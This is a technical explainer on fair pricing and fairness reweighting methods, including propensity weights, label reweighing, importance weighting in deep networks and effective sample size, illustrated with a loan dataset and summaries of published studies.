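Lindholm and colleagues compute m(x) without weighting the training data. They first fit an ordinary model on both X and A to estimate E[Y|x,a]. To price a customer, they run the model once for each possible group, ignoring the customer's actual group, and average the results with fixed shares. In the loan data this means averaging 0.90 and 0.80 to get 0.86. A partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's output varies with one feature, uses the same calculation.

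With only a few categories, the two methods give exactly the same result. In the insurance example, female smokers get a weight of 0.53 and male smokers a weight of 3.61. The weighted number of claims per smoker is (32 · 0.53 + 4 · 3.61)/157, which is again 0.200.

With many features, analysts need models to fill gaps in the data. Weighting needs a good estimate of the propensity P(a|x), while averaging needs a good estimate of the outcome in every group. Doubly robust methods combine both estimates. Averaging is practical because it works with any regression model and lets the insurer change the fixed shares without retraining. Weighting yields a single model that takes only X, which is easier to explain to someone who objects to race or sex appearing anywhere in the formula. Both methods need A in the training data but not for new cases.

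When a group is rare at some x, the weights become very large, which at least serves as a warning, whereas a model fitted on X and A will usually produce a number anyway. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of education data in which the category for girls' colleges contains no men. A regression can fill that gap by assuming that the difference between men and women is the same for every type of college, but no data could confirm the assumption.

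### How insurers use and dispute the predictor

Insurers often don't know their customers' ethnicity, and may not be allowed to ask. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a neural network for cases where the attribute is known for only some customers. The network takes only X as input, produces one price for each group, and predicts the missing attribute as a side task. On synthetic data, it did much better than a network trained only on the complete records.

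Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, consider the case in which a trusted third party holds only a version of the attribute that a privacy mechanism has scrambled. They develop estimators for known and unknown rates of scrambling. Without a correction, scrambling would distort the predictions in the loan example. Suppose the recorded group is wrong for a random 20% of applicants. Among those with a long history, the repayment rates of the two recorded groups would be 0.895 and 0.853, so the apparent difference shrinks from 10 points to 4. Averaging these rates with the recorded group shares gives 0.876, closer to the unawareness prediction of 0.882 than to the correct 0.86. A lender who knows that the error rate is 20% can recover the original counts with simple algebra. Otherwise, the lender can't tell whether the 4-point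 difference comes from a small real difference or from a large one with a lot of noise.

There is less agreement on whether m(x) is the right target. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* interprets EU law as permitting proxies for gender, even where they produce indirect discrimination, which would make the unawareness price already legal. Other rules restrict the proxies themselves. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers family medical history as well as genetic tests. It also describes efforts by Washington State regulators to restrict or ban credit-based insurance scores. Such a ban removes the whole feature, including the part that m(x) would keep.

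*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues instead that people who pay the same premium should have the same expected loss, whatever their group. The discrimination-free predictor fails this test in the loan example. Among applicants with a prediction of 0.86, 90% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 repay. Any other model that uses only credit history would also fail, since group 0 repays more often at both levels of history. The standard is coherent, but meeting it would require the lender to use A directly, the kind of use that the EU's gender rule forbids.

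*Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) instead proposes a premium that does not respond to small changes in the distribution of the protected attribute. The method looks for the probability distribution closest to the real one that gives such a premium and keeps expected losses at their original level. Keeping expected losses fixed is meant to avoid cross-subsidies and ensure that premiums cover losses on average, which the discrimination-free price does not guarantee.

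The 2022 proposal does not address how much the mix of protected groups differs between price classes. Wüthrich, who co-wrote it, has since measured this difference with Hansen and Weber in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026). In the loan data, group 1 makes up 18% of one class and 67% of the other, and replacing 0.882 and 0.633 with 0.86 and 0.66 does not change those shares. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich prove that below a certain minimum difference, an insurer can no longer charge everyone a price that matches their risk, because making the classes that similar means pooling people with different risks. The loan example has only two classes, so the lender could make them more alike only by merging them and assigning everyone 0.77.

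Regulators in Colorado and New York now require insurers to test for discrimination. One common test for proxies runs two regressions, one with the protected attribute and one without. If the coefficient of a rating factor shifts between them, the factor was acting as a proxy. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, trace this test to Pope and Sydnor. They point out that the usual formula for the uncertainty of the shift is wrong here, because a pricing algorithm always returns the same quote for the same customer profile. When they applied the test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the usual formula flagged none, but the corrected one found a statistically significant shift at all 34. At 16, the shift also exceeded the threshold for concern. The data were by zip code and race was inferred, so they present the results as an illustration, not an audit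 of any company.

Even with the right formula, such a test can miss the bias that weighting removes. The unweighted loan model's predictions depend only on credit history, so regressing them on history gives a coefficient of 0.25 with or without group as a variable. The test therefore shows no shift, although 5 of the 25 points came from using history as a proxy for group. To detect those 5 points, the auditor would have to run both regressions on actual repayments.

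### Why very flexible neural networks can ignore the weights

In the example so far, the 550 loan applicants with a long history share one prediction but have different outcomes, so the weights determine whose outcomes count for more. With hundreds of features, almost every record has its own x, and a large neural network can have enough adjustable parameters to fit every label, in which case it is called overparameterised. Once the network fits every record, every loss is practically zero, so changing the weights has practically no effect on the total loss.

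With cross-entropy, the loss never quite reaches zero, so training can continue indefinitely. Call the model's margin on a record how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary between yes and no. For large margins, the loss is close to e^(−margin), and a weight w has the same effect as shifting the margin:

w · e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − ln w)).

Even a weight of 256 shifts the margin by only 5.5. That is a big difference early in training, when margins are small. But the network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, and the fixed shift matters less as the margins grow.

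Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this happens in practice. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, each with nine random starting points. At first, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end of training, they had no clear effect. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. Networks trained with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78% of the time, so the random starting point mattered at least as much as the weighting.

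The effect also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, but this took over 100 epochs, and practitioners usually stop after 3 or 4. It faded even when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the image labels at random, which shows that a network can fit all the labels even when some are wrong. Their weights depended only on the class, but the argument about zero losses applies to any positive weights, including P(a)/P(a|x).

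Deleting part of one class from the training data shifted the network's predictions towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back. Resampling and weighting are therefore not interchangeable for a network that memorises its data. A record that appears twice is no harder to fit than one that appears once, but the network cannot fit a record that has been removed.

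An L2 penalty, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect because it stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the margins and did not restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 result unsatisfying because the strength of the weights then depends on the size of a penalty that is unrelated to them. Reweighting by propensity aims to move the predictions all the way to m(x), and a penalty of arbitrary size may leave them well short of it.

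Later theory has mostly confirmed the finding. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why the influence of the weights declines during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to methods that update the weights during training. It proves that overparameterised models end up close to the unweighted solution, and that a small penalty doesn't help if the network still fits nearly all of its training data. The L2 result suggests that a larger penalty can help, but only if the network fits the training data less closely.

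Changing the loss function can also keep the weights influential in a network that fits every record. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that fall off as a power of the margin, such as 1/margin, instead of exponentially. With such a loss, a weight rescales the margin instead of shifting it. For example, a weight of 4 on a loss of 1/margin has the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, which stays significant however large the margin gets.

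The most common remedy is to stop early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all of them by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same solution, and weighting changes only the order in which the network learns. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication of Byrd and Lipton's work, also found that weighting had a strong effect early in training, which then faded.

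Early stopping also helps because m(x) is a probability such as 0.86, while a network that has fitted every yes and no label gives answers close to 0 or 1. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that, for logistic regression, a simpler model, stopping early gives well-calibrated probabilities and training to convergence does not. They also showed that early stopping leads to nearly the same solution as an L2 penalty. Neither result gives the step at which a weighted network is closest to m(x). A reasonable guide is the weighted loss on records held back from training, since the network cannot memorise them.

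None of this applies to a logistic regression with a dozen features and thousands of applicants, which cannot fit every record, so the weights still affect its fit. For a large network, fitting on X and A and then averaging the predictions avoids the problem of vanishing weights, but the averages are only as good as the network's probabilities for each group.

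## Weights based on the label instead of the features

Common fairness toolkits include a method called label reweighing, which is similar to propensity weighting and easily confused with it. Propensity weights divide P(a) by P(a|x), while label reweighing divides P(a) by P(a|y), the group's share among people with the same label.

The derivation of propensity weights doesn't require x to be a set of features. For any variable z, the weight P(a)/P(a|z) makes the group independent of z while preserving the distribution of z and the distribution of everything else given a and z. The denominator can therefore also condition on the features and the label together. The table shows the effect of each choice on the loan data when the model uses only credit history. The last column is the gap between the two groups' average predictions among real, unweighted applicants.

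| Denominator | Weighted joint distribution | Independent of A | Prediction, long history | Prediction, no long history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | P(a,x,y) | Nothing | 0.882 | 0.633 | 0.124 |
| P(a\|y) | P(a)·P(y)·P(x\|a,y) | Label | 0.849 | 0.676 | 0.087 |
| P(a\|x) | P(a)·P(x)·P(y\|a,x) | Features | 0.860 | 0.660 | 0.100 |
| P(a\|x,y) | P(a)·P(x,y) | Features and label | 0.882 | 0.633 | 0.124 |

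### Label reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measure discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of the favourable label. Their weight compares how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were independent with how common it actually is:

w(a,y) = P(a)·P(y) / P(a,y) = P(a) / P(a|y).

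Their example has ten job applicants. Four of the five men were accepted, but only two of the five women. If sex and outcome were independent, accepted women would make up 0.5 · 0.6 = 30% of the records. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. The same calculation gives rejected women a weight of 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. In the weighted data, the acceptance rate is 60% for both sexes.

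In the loan data, applicants who repaid get a weight of 0.91 in group 0 and 1.18 in group 1. Those who defaulted get 1.53 and 0.66, respectively. Both groups then have a weighted repayment rate of 77%, but the features hardly change. About 73% of group 0 and 27% of group 1 have a long credit history in the weighted data, compared with 75% and 25% before. Someone guessing an applicant's group from credit history would still be right 73% of the time.

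Label reweighing nevertheless leaves a smaller gap between the average predictions than propensity weighting does, 0.087 against 0.100, because its model underestimates the effect of credit history. A long history adds 20 points to the repayment rate within each group, but only about 17 points to this model's prediction. This happens because label reweighing changes the repayment rates inside each group. Group 1 has few long histories, so it can only reach 77% overall if its members repay more often than members of group 0 with the same history. In the weighted data, group 1 repays 88% of the time with a long history and 73% without one, against 84% and 58% for group 0. In the real data, group 1 repays 10 points less often than group 0 with the same history.

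A model that also receives A will learn these reversed differences. Its average predictions for real applicants are 0.776 in group 0 and 0.767 in group 1, which is close to demographic parity, but it gets there by giving members of group 1 higher scores than members of group 0 with identical credit histories. Kamiran and Calders prefer models that don't use the sensitive attribute when predicting, partly because such "reverse discrimination" may create legal liability. But when the model doesn't receive A, about 70% of the original gap remains.

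Sources differ on what the method achieves. Kamiran and Calders thought a classifier trained on discrimination-free data would probably discriminate less, and they tested this. The documentation of AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, says that the weights ensure fairness "before classification", which is true of the label rates in the data. The documentation of Holistic AI, another toolkit, says that training on the weighted data ensures a model free from discrimination. The loan example contradicts this claim, at least under Kamiran and Calders' definition of discrimination.

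Their own experiments included a census dataset of 48,842 people, in which men were 19 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income. A decision tree predicted high incomes more often for men, by 16.5 points when it could use sex and 16.7 when it could not. Label reweighing reduced such gaps and kept accuracy high, but two more targeted methods generally did better. "Massaging" flips the labels of borderline cases, and "preferential sampling" duplicates or drops them. Preferential sampling cut the gap of one nearest-neighbour classifier from 17.9 points to 0.1. Borderline records are most likely to change a yes-or-no decision, but label reweighing gives the same weight to every record with the same group and label.

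The method is probably popular largely because it is convenient. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, it needs four counts and no model of the propensity. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standard information sheets on bias mitigation, describes it as effectively independent of the model, provided the model can use weights.

### Why conditioning on both changes nothing

If balancing the label is useful and balancing the features is useful, balancing both sounds better still. The weight would be

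w(a,x,y) = P(a) / P(a|x,y).

Multiplying the original joint distribution by this weight gives

P(a,x,y) · P(a) / P(a|x,y) = P(x,y) · P(a),

because P(a,x,y) = P(x,y)·P(a|x,y). The group is now independent of features and label jointly. However, a model that never sees A depends only on the distribution of x and y, and to get that we add up over the groups:

Σₐ P(x,y) · P(a) = P(x,y).

This is the original distribution. For any model f and any loss, the expected weighted loss is therefore the same as the expected unweighted loss:

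Σₐ,ₓ,ᵧ P(a,x,y) · w(a,x,y) · loss(f(x),y) = Σₓ,ᵧ P(x,y) · loss(f(x),y).

Since this is true of every f, the best f is also the same, whether the model is a straight line or a neural network. The only requirement is that every group occurs at every combination of x and y in the data.

In the loan data, 485 applicants with a long history repaid, 405 from group 0 and 80 from group 1. The weights change these counts to 291 and 194, a 60:40 split, but the total stays at 485. The total for applicants with a long history who defaulted also stays at 65, so the model still predicts a repayment probability of 485/550 = 0.882 for a long history.

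The weights leave in place all 5 points of credit history's effect that come from its role as a proxy. They give both groups the pooled repayment rate at each level of history, and the pooled rates already include the proxy effect. An auditor who looked only at the weighted data would find nothing wrong, because 55% of applicants in each group have a long history, 77% repay, and the groups' repayment rates match at each level of history. Even a model that receives A would learn from the weighted data to ignore it and reproduce the unawareness predictions.

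Propensity weights avoid this problem because they leave the group differences in P(y|x,a) in place.

### Which group pays for label reweighing

Equalising label rates can narrow the gap in acceptance rates between two groups by making one worse off without helping the other. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* gives a toy example with two people in group A and four in group B. Before reweighting, the model accepts nobody from A and three people from B. Afterwards, it accepts nobody from A and one person from B. The gap falls from 75 percentage points to 25, while accuracy stays at four out of six.

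Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied when this happens with label reweighing. They simulated a medical condition in two groups under six set-ups. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population. The condition's prevalence was about 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A and always 10% in group B. They ran each set-up 3,000 times, each time drawing 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. They trained six kinds of classifier with and without the weights: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. They counted a predicted probability of at least 50% as positive.

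The weights made almost no difference when the groups had equal prevalence. When prevalence differed, they narrowed the gap in false negative rates, the share of people with the condition whom the model misses. When group A was the minority and had higher prevalence, the gap under logistic regression fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. But most of that change came from group A's rate rising from 30.7% to 36.8%, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

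The table gives the logistic regression results for whichever group had the higher prevalence. The last column shows how much of the narrowing came from this group getting worse.

| Higher-prevalence group | Prevalence | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 | Share of narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | 13.5% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
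| Half, group A | 13.5% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 | 42% |
| Half, group B | 10% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 | 42% |
| Majority (80%) | 10% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

The shift in log-odds explains most of this pattern. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Within group a, label reweighing multiplies every positive record by one number and every negative record by another. The odds at every x therefore change by the same factor, and the logit changes by

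logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1 | A=a).

This moves each group's prevalence towards the overall prevalence, which is an average weighted by group size and so lies closer to the larger group's. For example, if 20% of people belong to a group with a prevalence of 13.5% and 80% to a group with a prevalence of 10%, the overall prevalence is 10.7%. The smaller group's prevalence then has to move 2.8 percentage points to reach it, and the larger group's only 0.7.

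A shift of −0.26 lowers a predicted probability of 56% to just under 50%, so members of the minority whose original prediction was between 50% and 56% lose their positive result. The number of missed cases this produces also depends on how many sick people are near the threshold, which is why group B, with half the population, had a larger rise than group A for nearly the same shift.

The formula matches the loan data. Group 0's shift is logit 0.77 − logit 0.85 = −0.53, which lowers the repayment rate among its members with a long history from 90% to 84%, the weighted rate given above. Ionescu and colleagues state the result for a correctly specified logistic regression that includes group membership and is fitted to a large sample with no penalty on its parameters.

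The weights raised the false negative rate of the higher-prevalence minority for all six classifiers, by between 3.9 and 6.2 points. The decision tree's gap was only 0.3 points without the weights, but 4.3 points in the other direction with them. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and set-up. People near the threshold are about as likely to have the condition as not, so switching their predictions trades missed cases for false alarms at nearly one to one. Someone who checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would conclude that the weights had improved fairness with no downside.

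The weights also helped the minority when it had the lower prevalence. Its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0.

The simulated labels were accurate, and the conclusion depends on this. Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to explain why. If a minority really has more cases and doctors record them properly, label reweighing will hide some of them. If doctors screen the minority less often, its recorded prevalence may be too low, and raising its predictions could correct the error. The researchers did not simulate the second case. They also used a single threshold and no real patients, and they did not test alternatives such as a separate threshold for each group.

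In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, the three ordinary features were independent of the group, so the models could tell the groups apart only because they received A as an input. Here the propensity is the same for everyone in a group, so every propensity weight equals 1 and weighting would change nothing. The harm they measured comes from forcing the groups' label rates together, which propensity weights don't attempt. Their numbers also don't apply directly to a model without A, where group differences enter through proxies.

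### Treating the labels as biased

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from the assumption that the labels are wrong. Someone who meant to be accurate, but was biased against certain groups, has overwritten the true labels. Among all labellings with a given amount of bias, the observed one is assumed to be as close as possible to the truth. It follows that the observed label probabilities are the true ones multiplied by an exponential factor, which weights can undo. For demographic parity with non-overlapping groups, the weights are

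e^λ / (1 + e^λ) for a positive label and 1 / (1 + e^λ) for a negative one,

with a separate λ for each group. The algorithm begins with λ = 0 and trains a model. If the model gives a group too few positive predictions, the algorithm raises that group's λ and trains again. Label reweighing stops once the data are balanced, while this procedure continues until the predictions are.

Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right λ, training on the weighted biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of features. To test this, they took a standard set of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A classifier trained on these labels without weights got 88.2% of test images right, one trained with the weights got 96.2%, and one trained on the true labels got 97.9%.

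In that test they knew that the true share of 2s was 10%, and the algorithm used it as its target. Nobody has such a figure for loans or arrests. The proof assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness condition, which for parity means equal true repayment rates in both groups. If the recorded rates of 85% and 65% are accurate, the weights introduce an error. The loss of measured accuracy varied a lot. For parity on census income data, the gap measure fell from 0.117 to 0.004 and the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On a dataset of crime in US communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. These error rates are calculated against the recorded labels, so they don't measure whether the model moved closer to the truth.

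Jiang and Nachum also make a legal argument for weights. They cite the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst and warn that changing labels or features may be prohibited because it can look like training on falsified data. This concern would apply to massaging and to Johndrow and Lum's adjusted features, whereas weights leave every record unchanged. Even so, giving group 1's defaulters a weight of 0.66 changes the training loss about as much as deleting a third of them would.

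### Variants with other aims

For people who trust the labels, parity is often the wrong target. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, aim for equalized odds instead. This condition requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. Label reweighing gives each group the overall ratio of positive to negative labels, 77:23 in the loan data. FairBalance makes the ratio 1:1 in every group, with weights proportional to

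P(a) / P(a,y).

Under simplifying assumptions, Yu and colleagues prove that equalized odds requires the weighted ratio to be the same in every group. A ratio of 1:1 also guarantees a zero average odds difference in the training data. This measure averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, so opposite gaps can cancel. On the census data, a version of the measure based on predicted probabilities was 0.14 without weights, 0.04 with label reweighing and 0.02 with FairBalance. Accuracy was 85%, 84% and 81%, respectively. Across eight datasets, FairBalance was always in the top rank on this measure, but label reweighing did better on the gap in true positive rates alone.

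FairBalance's weights also make defaults as common as repayments, so a model of the loan data that uses only credit history would predict probabilities of 0.63 and 0.38. These still rank applicants correctly, but a lender couldn't use them to set an interest rate.

*FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) extends label reweighing to continuous outcomes and attributes, such as a community's crime rate and racial composition. Because an exact value may occur only once, the method replaces counts with estimated densities. When the attribute was the percentage of a community's residents in a racial group, the dependence between prediction and attribute, given the true crime rate, fell from 0.205 to 0.011 or 0.013, depending on how the densities were estimated. The model's R², the share of variation it explained, fell from 0.63 to about 0.53.

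Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than it looks, because deleting A would give the same one. They prove that predictions are independent of A given Y in the training data, provided that X is independent of A given Y. Under that assumption, P(x|a,y) equals P(x|y), so the weighted distribution becomes P(a)·P(x,y). As the proof above shows, weights that produce this distribution change nothing for a model that never sees A. The experiments are better evidence for the method, because real features rarely satisfy the assumption.

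Image researchers use similar weights to counter spurious correlations. For example, a network may learn to recognise women by their blond hair if most blond people in its training photographs are women. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) weights each image by 1/P(u|b), where u is the attribute that defines the class and b is the irrelevant one. If the label y is used for u and the sensitive attribute a for b, the weight becomes 1/P(y|a). This is the label reweighing weight without the numerator P(y), because P(a)/P(a|y) equals P(y)/P(y|a).

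In one test, the background colour matched the digit in all but 0.5% of training images. Weighting the loss raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 80.2% to 96.2%. On photographs of small objects with misleading image noise, accuracy rose only from 28.0% to 36.5%, while another method reached 45.5%. When nobody has recorded the irrelevant attribute, Do and colleagues train a second network to rely on it and use that network's predictions to calculate the weights.

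The goal is less controversial here than in lending because a digit's background colour has nothing to do with its value. The test images also lack the correlation between colour and digit, so the weighted training data resemble the data used to judge the model, which is not the case for a lender.

### Fixed weights and searched-for weights

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) compares the standard label reweighing formula with three methods that alter the data. On the census data, reweighing reduced the difference in label rates from 0.195 to 0.000 and left the number of high earners at 11,687. A method that learns new representations of the records cut that number to 4,664, and on German credit data it labelled all 1,000 applicants as good risks.

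Label reweighing sets that difference to zero by definition. The same measure showed no improvement for a method that edits features while keeping people's ranks within their group, because it depends only on groups and labels. Propensity weights would also score badly on it, leaving a difference of 0.10 in the loan data. The results after training are more useful. With label reweighing, a logistic regression on the census data had smaller gaps between groups at most decision thresholds, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) stayed about the same.

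*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* tests whether a computer search can find better weights than the formula. The search still uses one weight for each combination of group and label. It starts with 20 random sets of weights, trains a random forest with each, and combines and mutates the most successful sets over 50 generations. The paper compares the evolved weights with label reweighing and equal weights on 11 datasets, using 20 random splits of each dataset and training 1,000 models per method and split. It scores each method by the area covered by its best trade-offs between predictive performance and fairness.

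The weights found by search beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only 2 when the goals were accuracy and a measure of false negatives. When the performance goal was ranking positive cases above negative ones, they beat both alternatives on 7 datasets for parity and 5 for false negatives. Label reweighing did not differ significantly from equal weights on either fairness measure. For parity, the estimated difference was 0.045 in favour of label reweighing, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.136.

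However, the score favors the search. The search's 1,000 models use many different weights, so they cover a range of trade-offs, while the 1,000 models for label reweighing differ only in their random seeds. The study also used the test data to choose each method's best trade-offs, whereas a lender would have to choose one set of weights before knowing new applicants' outcomes.

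## Why exact weights can still fail in a finite sample

Up to now, the 1,000 loan applicants have been both the sample and the whole population, so the weights balanced them exactly. Suppose instead that the loan table describes a large population, and that a lender who knows the true propensities draws a new sample from it. The weights are still 0.73 and 1.8 in group 0 and 2.2 and 0.6 in group 1, with no estimation error, but the weighted results can be far from the population's true values.

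Most of the theory on this comes from importance sampling, which uses weighted draws from one distribution to learn about another. Here the draws come from one group, and the distribution of interest is the target population.

### Unbiased but variable

The weights make a group's feature distribution match the population's, so the weighted average of any function of the features within the group is an unbiased estimate of the population average. The errors average to zero over all the samples the lender might have drawn, but the estimate from the lender's one sample can still be wrong.

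Suppose the sample contains 400 applicants from group 1. About 100 of them should have a long credit history, with a standard deviation of about 9. If 110 do, they count as 242 applicants after weighting and the other 290 count as 174, so 58% of the weighted group has a long history instead of 55%. If only 90 do, the share is 52%. The weights correct for the difference between group 1 and the population, but not for a chance surplus in the sample, and they count each surplus applicant 2.2 times. The weighted share has a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the unweighted share.

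The denominator of these shares is the actual total of the weights, 416 in the first case, instead of the expected 400. This common practice makes the shares add up to 100%, but it slightly biases the estimate. The bias is of order 1/n for a sample of n records, as Yao and Tikhonov (2026) note in *Post-stratified importance sampling*.

### Effective sample size

Suppose n records have independent outcomes with the same variance σ². Their weighted average then has variance σ²·Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average of m records has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

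m = (Σw)² / Σw².

This m is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. It equals n if all weights are the same and 1 if a single record has all the weight. The original loan data give these figures:

| | Records | Sum of squared weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 600 | 728 | 495 |
| Group 1 | 400 | 592 | 270 |
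| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,320 | 758 |

Group 1 loses about a third of its sample and group 0 less than a fifth, because group 1 differs more from the population.

*Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) interprets the effective sample size as the expected number of pairs of records drawn until one pair contains the same record twice. The records are drawn at random with replacement, with probability proportional to their weights. The paper also discusses a stricter measure, the total weight divided by the largest weight, which is 1,000/2.2 = 455 for the loan data.

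Both measures use only the weights, but the actual loss of precision also depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. In group 1, the heavily weighted applicants with long histories repay 80% of the time and the others 60%, so the heavy weights fall on the more predictable outcomes. If the number of long histories is fixed, weighting raises the variance of the group's estimated repayment rate by only 17%, which is equivalent to shrinking the group from 400 applicants to 341 rather than to 270.

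### Why the loss depends on the difference between groups

In a large sample, the average weight is close to 1, so the effective share of the records is close to 1 divided by the mean squared weight. Within group a, the mean squared weight is

Σₓ P(x|a) · [P(x)/P(x|a)]² = 1 + Σₓ [P(x) − P(x|a)]² / P(x|a).

The last sum is the chi-squared divergence between the population's features and the group's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows large when features common in the population are rare in the group. For group 1 it is 0.3²/0.25 + 0.3²/0.75 = 0.48, so the mean squared weight is 1.48, and 400/1.48 is again 270.

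A different formula for the weights cannot avoid this loss, because the only weights based on x that produce the distribution P(x) within a group are proportional to P(x)/P(x|a). The lender can reduce the loss only by accepting imperfect balance, changing the target population or using different features.

The mean squared weight can be infinite even when overlap holds. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with the same mean in both groups, but its standard deviation in group 1 is less than 71% (1/√2) of that in group 0. Every value can occur in both groups, but extreme values are so much rarer in group 1 that the mean of its squared weights is infinite. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri derive this threshold for two normal distributions in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. They also trained classifiers on weighted points from a distribution narrower than the target. When the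 training distribution's standard deviation was 0.75 of the target's, learning succeeded fairly quickly. At 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

### How the loss grows with the number of features

Small differences between groups add up quickly across many features. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have d independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean half a standard deviation higher in group 1. If r is the ratio P(x|A=1)/P(x|A=0), the weight of a record from group 0 is (1 + r)/2, because P(x) is the average of the two group distributions.

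Within group 0, r has an average of 1. For one feature, r² has an average of e^(1/4), because a shift of δ standard deviations gives e^(δ²). With independent features the ratios multiply, and so do their mean squares, a rule that Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* to explain why weights for long sequences of events become unmanageable. For d features, r² therefore has an average of e^(d/4), and the mean squared weight is

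(1 + 2·1 + e^(d/4)) / 4 = (3 + e^(d/4)) / 4.

By symmetry, it is the same in group 1.

| Features (d) | Accuracy of the best guess of the group | Mean squared weight | Effective share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.07 | 93% |
| 4 | 69% | 1.43 | 70% |
| 16 | 84% | 14.4 | 7% |
| 40 | 94% | 5,507 | 0.02% |

To get an effective sample of 100 in each group, the lender would need about 143 records per group with 4 features and 1,440 with 16. With 40 features, which is not many for a credit file, it would need about 550,000 per group.

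Yes/no features behave the same way as the 16 normal features. The first section described 101 independent yes/no features, each present in 55% of one group and 45% of the other, which together can be used to predict a person's group correctly 84% of the time. They also leave an effective share of about 7%.

If one group is a small minority, it loses a larger share of its effective sample size than the majority does. With 16 features and a group that makes up 5% of the population, the effective sample size is 88% of the actual size in the majority but only 2% in the minority. In a sample of 10,000 people, the minority's 500 members would have an effective sample size of about 10.

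The effective share depends on how much independent information the features carry about the group. If the 40 features were copies of a single one, the share would still be 93%. A feature that doesn't help predict the group, given the others, doesn't change the weights.

### When the sample looks better than it is

An analyst normally calculates the effective sample size from the sampled records, which may not include the people with the largest weights. Suppose two groups are the same size, and everyone in group 0 has a long credit history, but only one in 10,000 members of group 1 does. Each of those rare members has a weight of about 5,000, and everyone else in group 1 has a weight of 0.5. The mean squared weight in group 1 is about 2,500, so the true effective share is 0.04%.

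A sample of 1,000 people from group 1 has a 90% chance of containing nobody with a long history. All the weights are then 0.5, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000, the maximum possible. If the sample includes one such person, the formula gives 1.2. The average weight is 0.5 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. Over many samples, these averages have a mean of 1, as they should, but no single sample has an average weight close to 1.

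In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) recommend checking whether the largest weight is a small share of the total, for instance below 1% on average over repeated samples. They also give a counterexample to this test, using a distribution of the same kind as the example above. With samples of 1,000, the example itself fails the test, because the largest weight averages about 9% of the total. But if only one in a million members of group 1 had a long history, the average would be about 0.2%, and a sample of 1,000 would wrongly pass.

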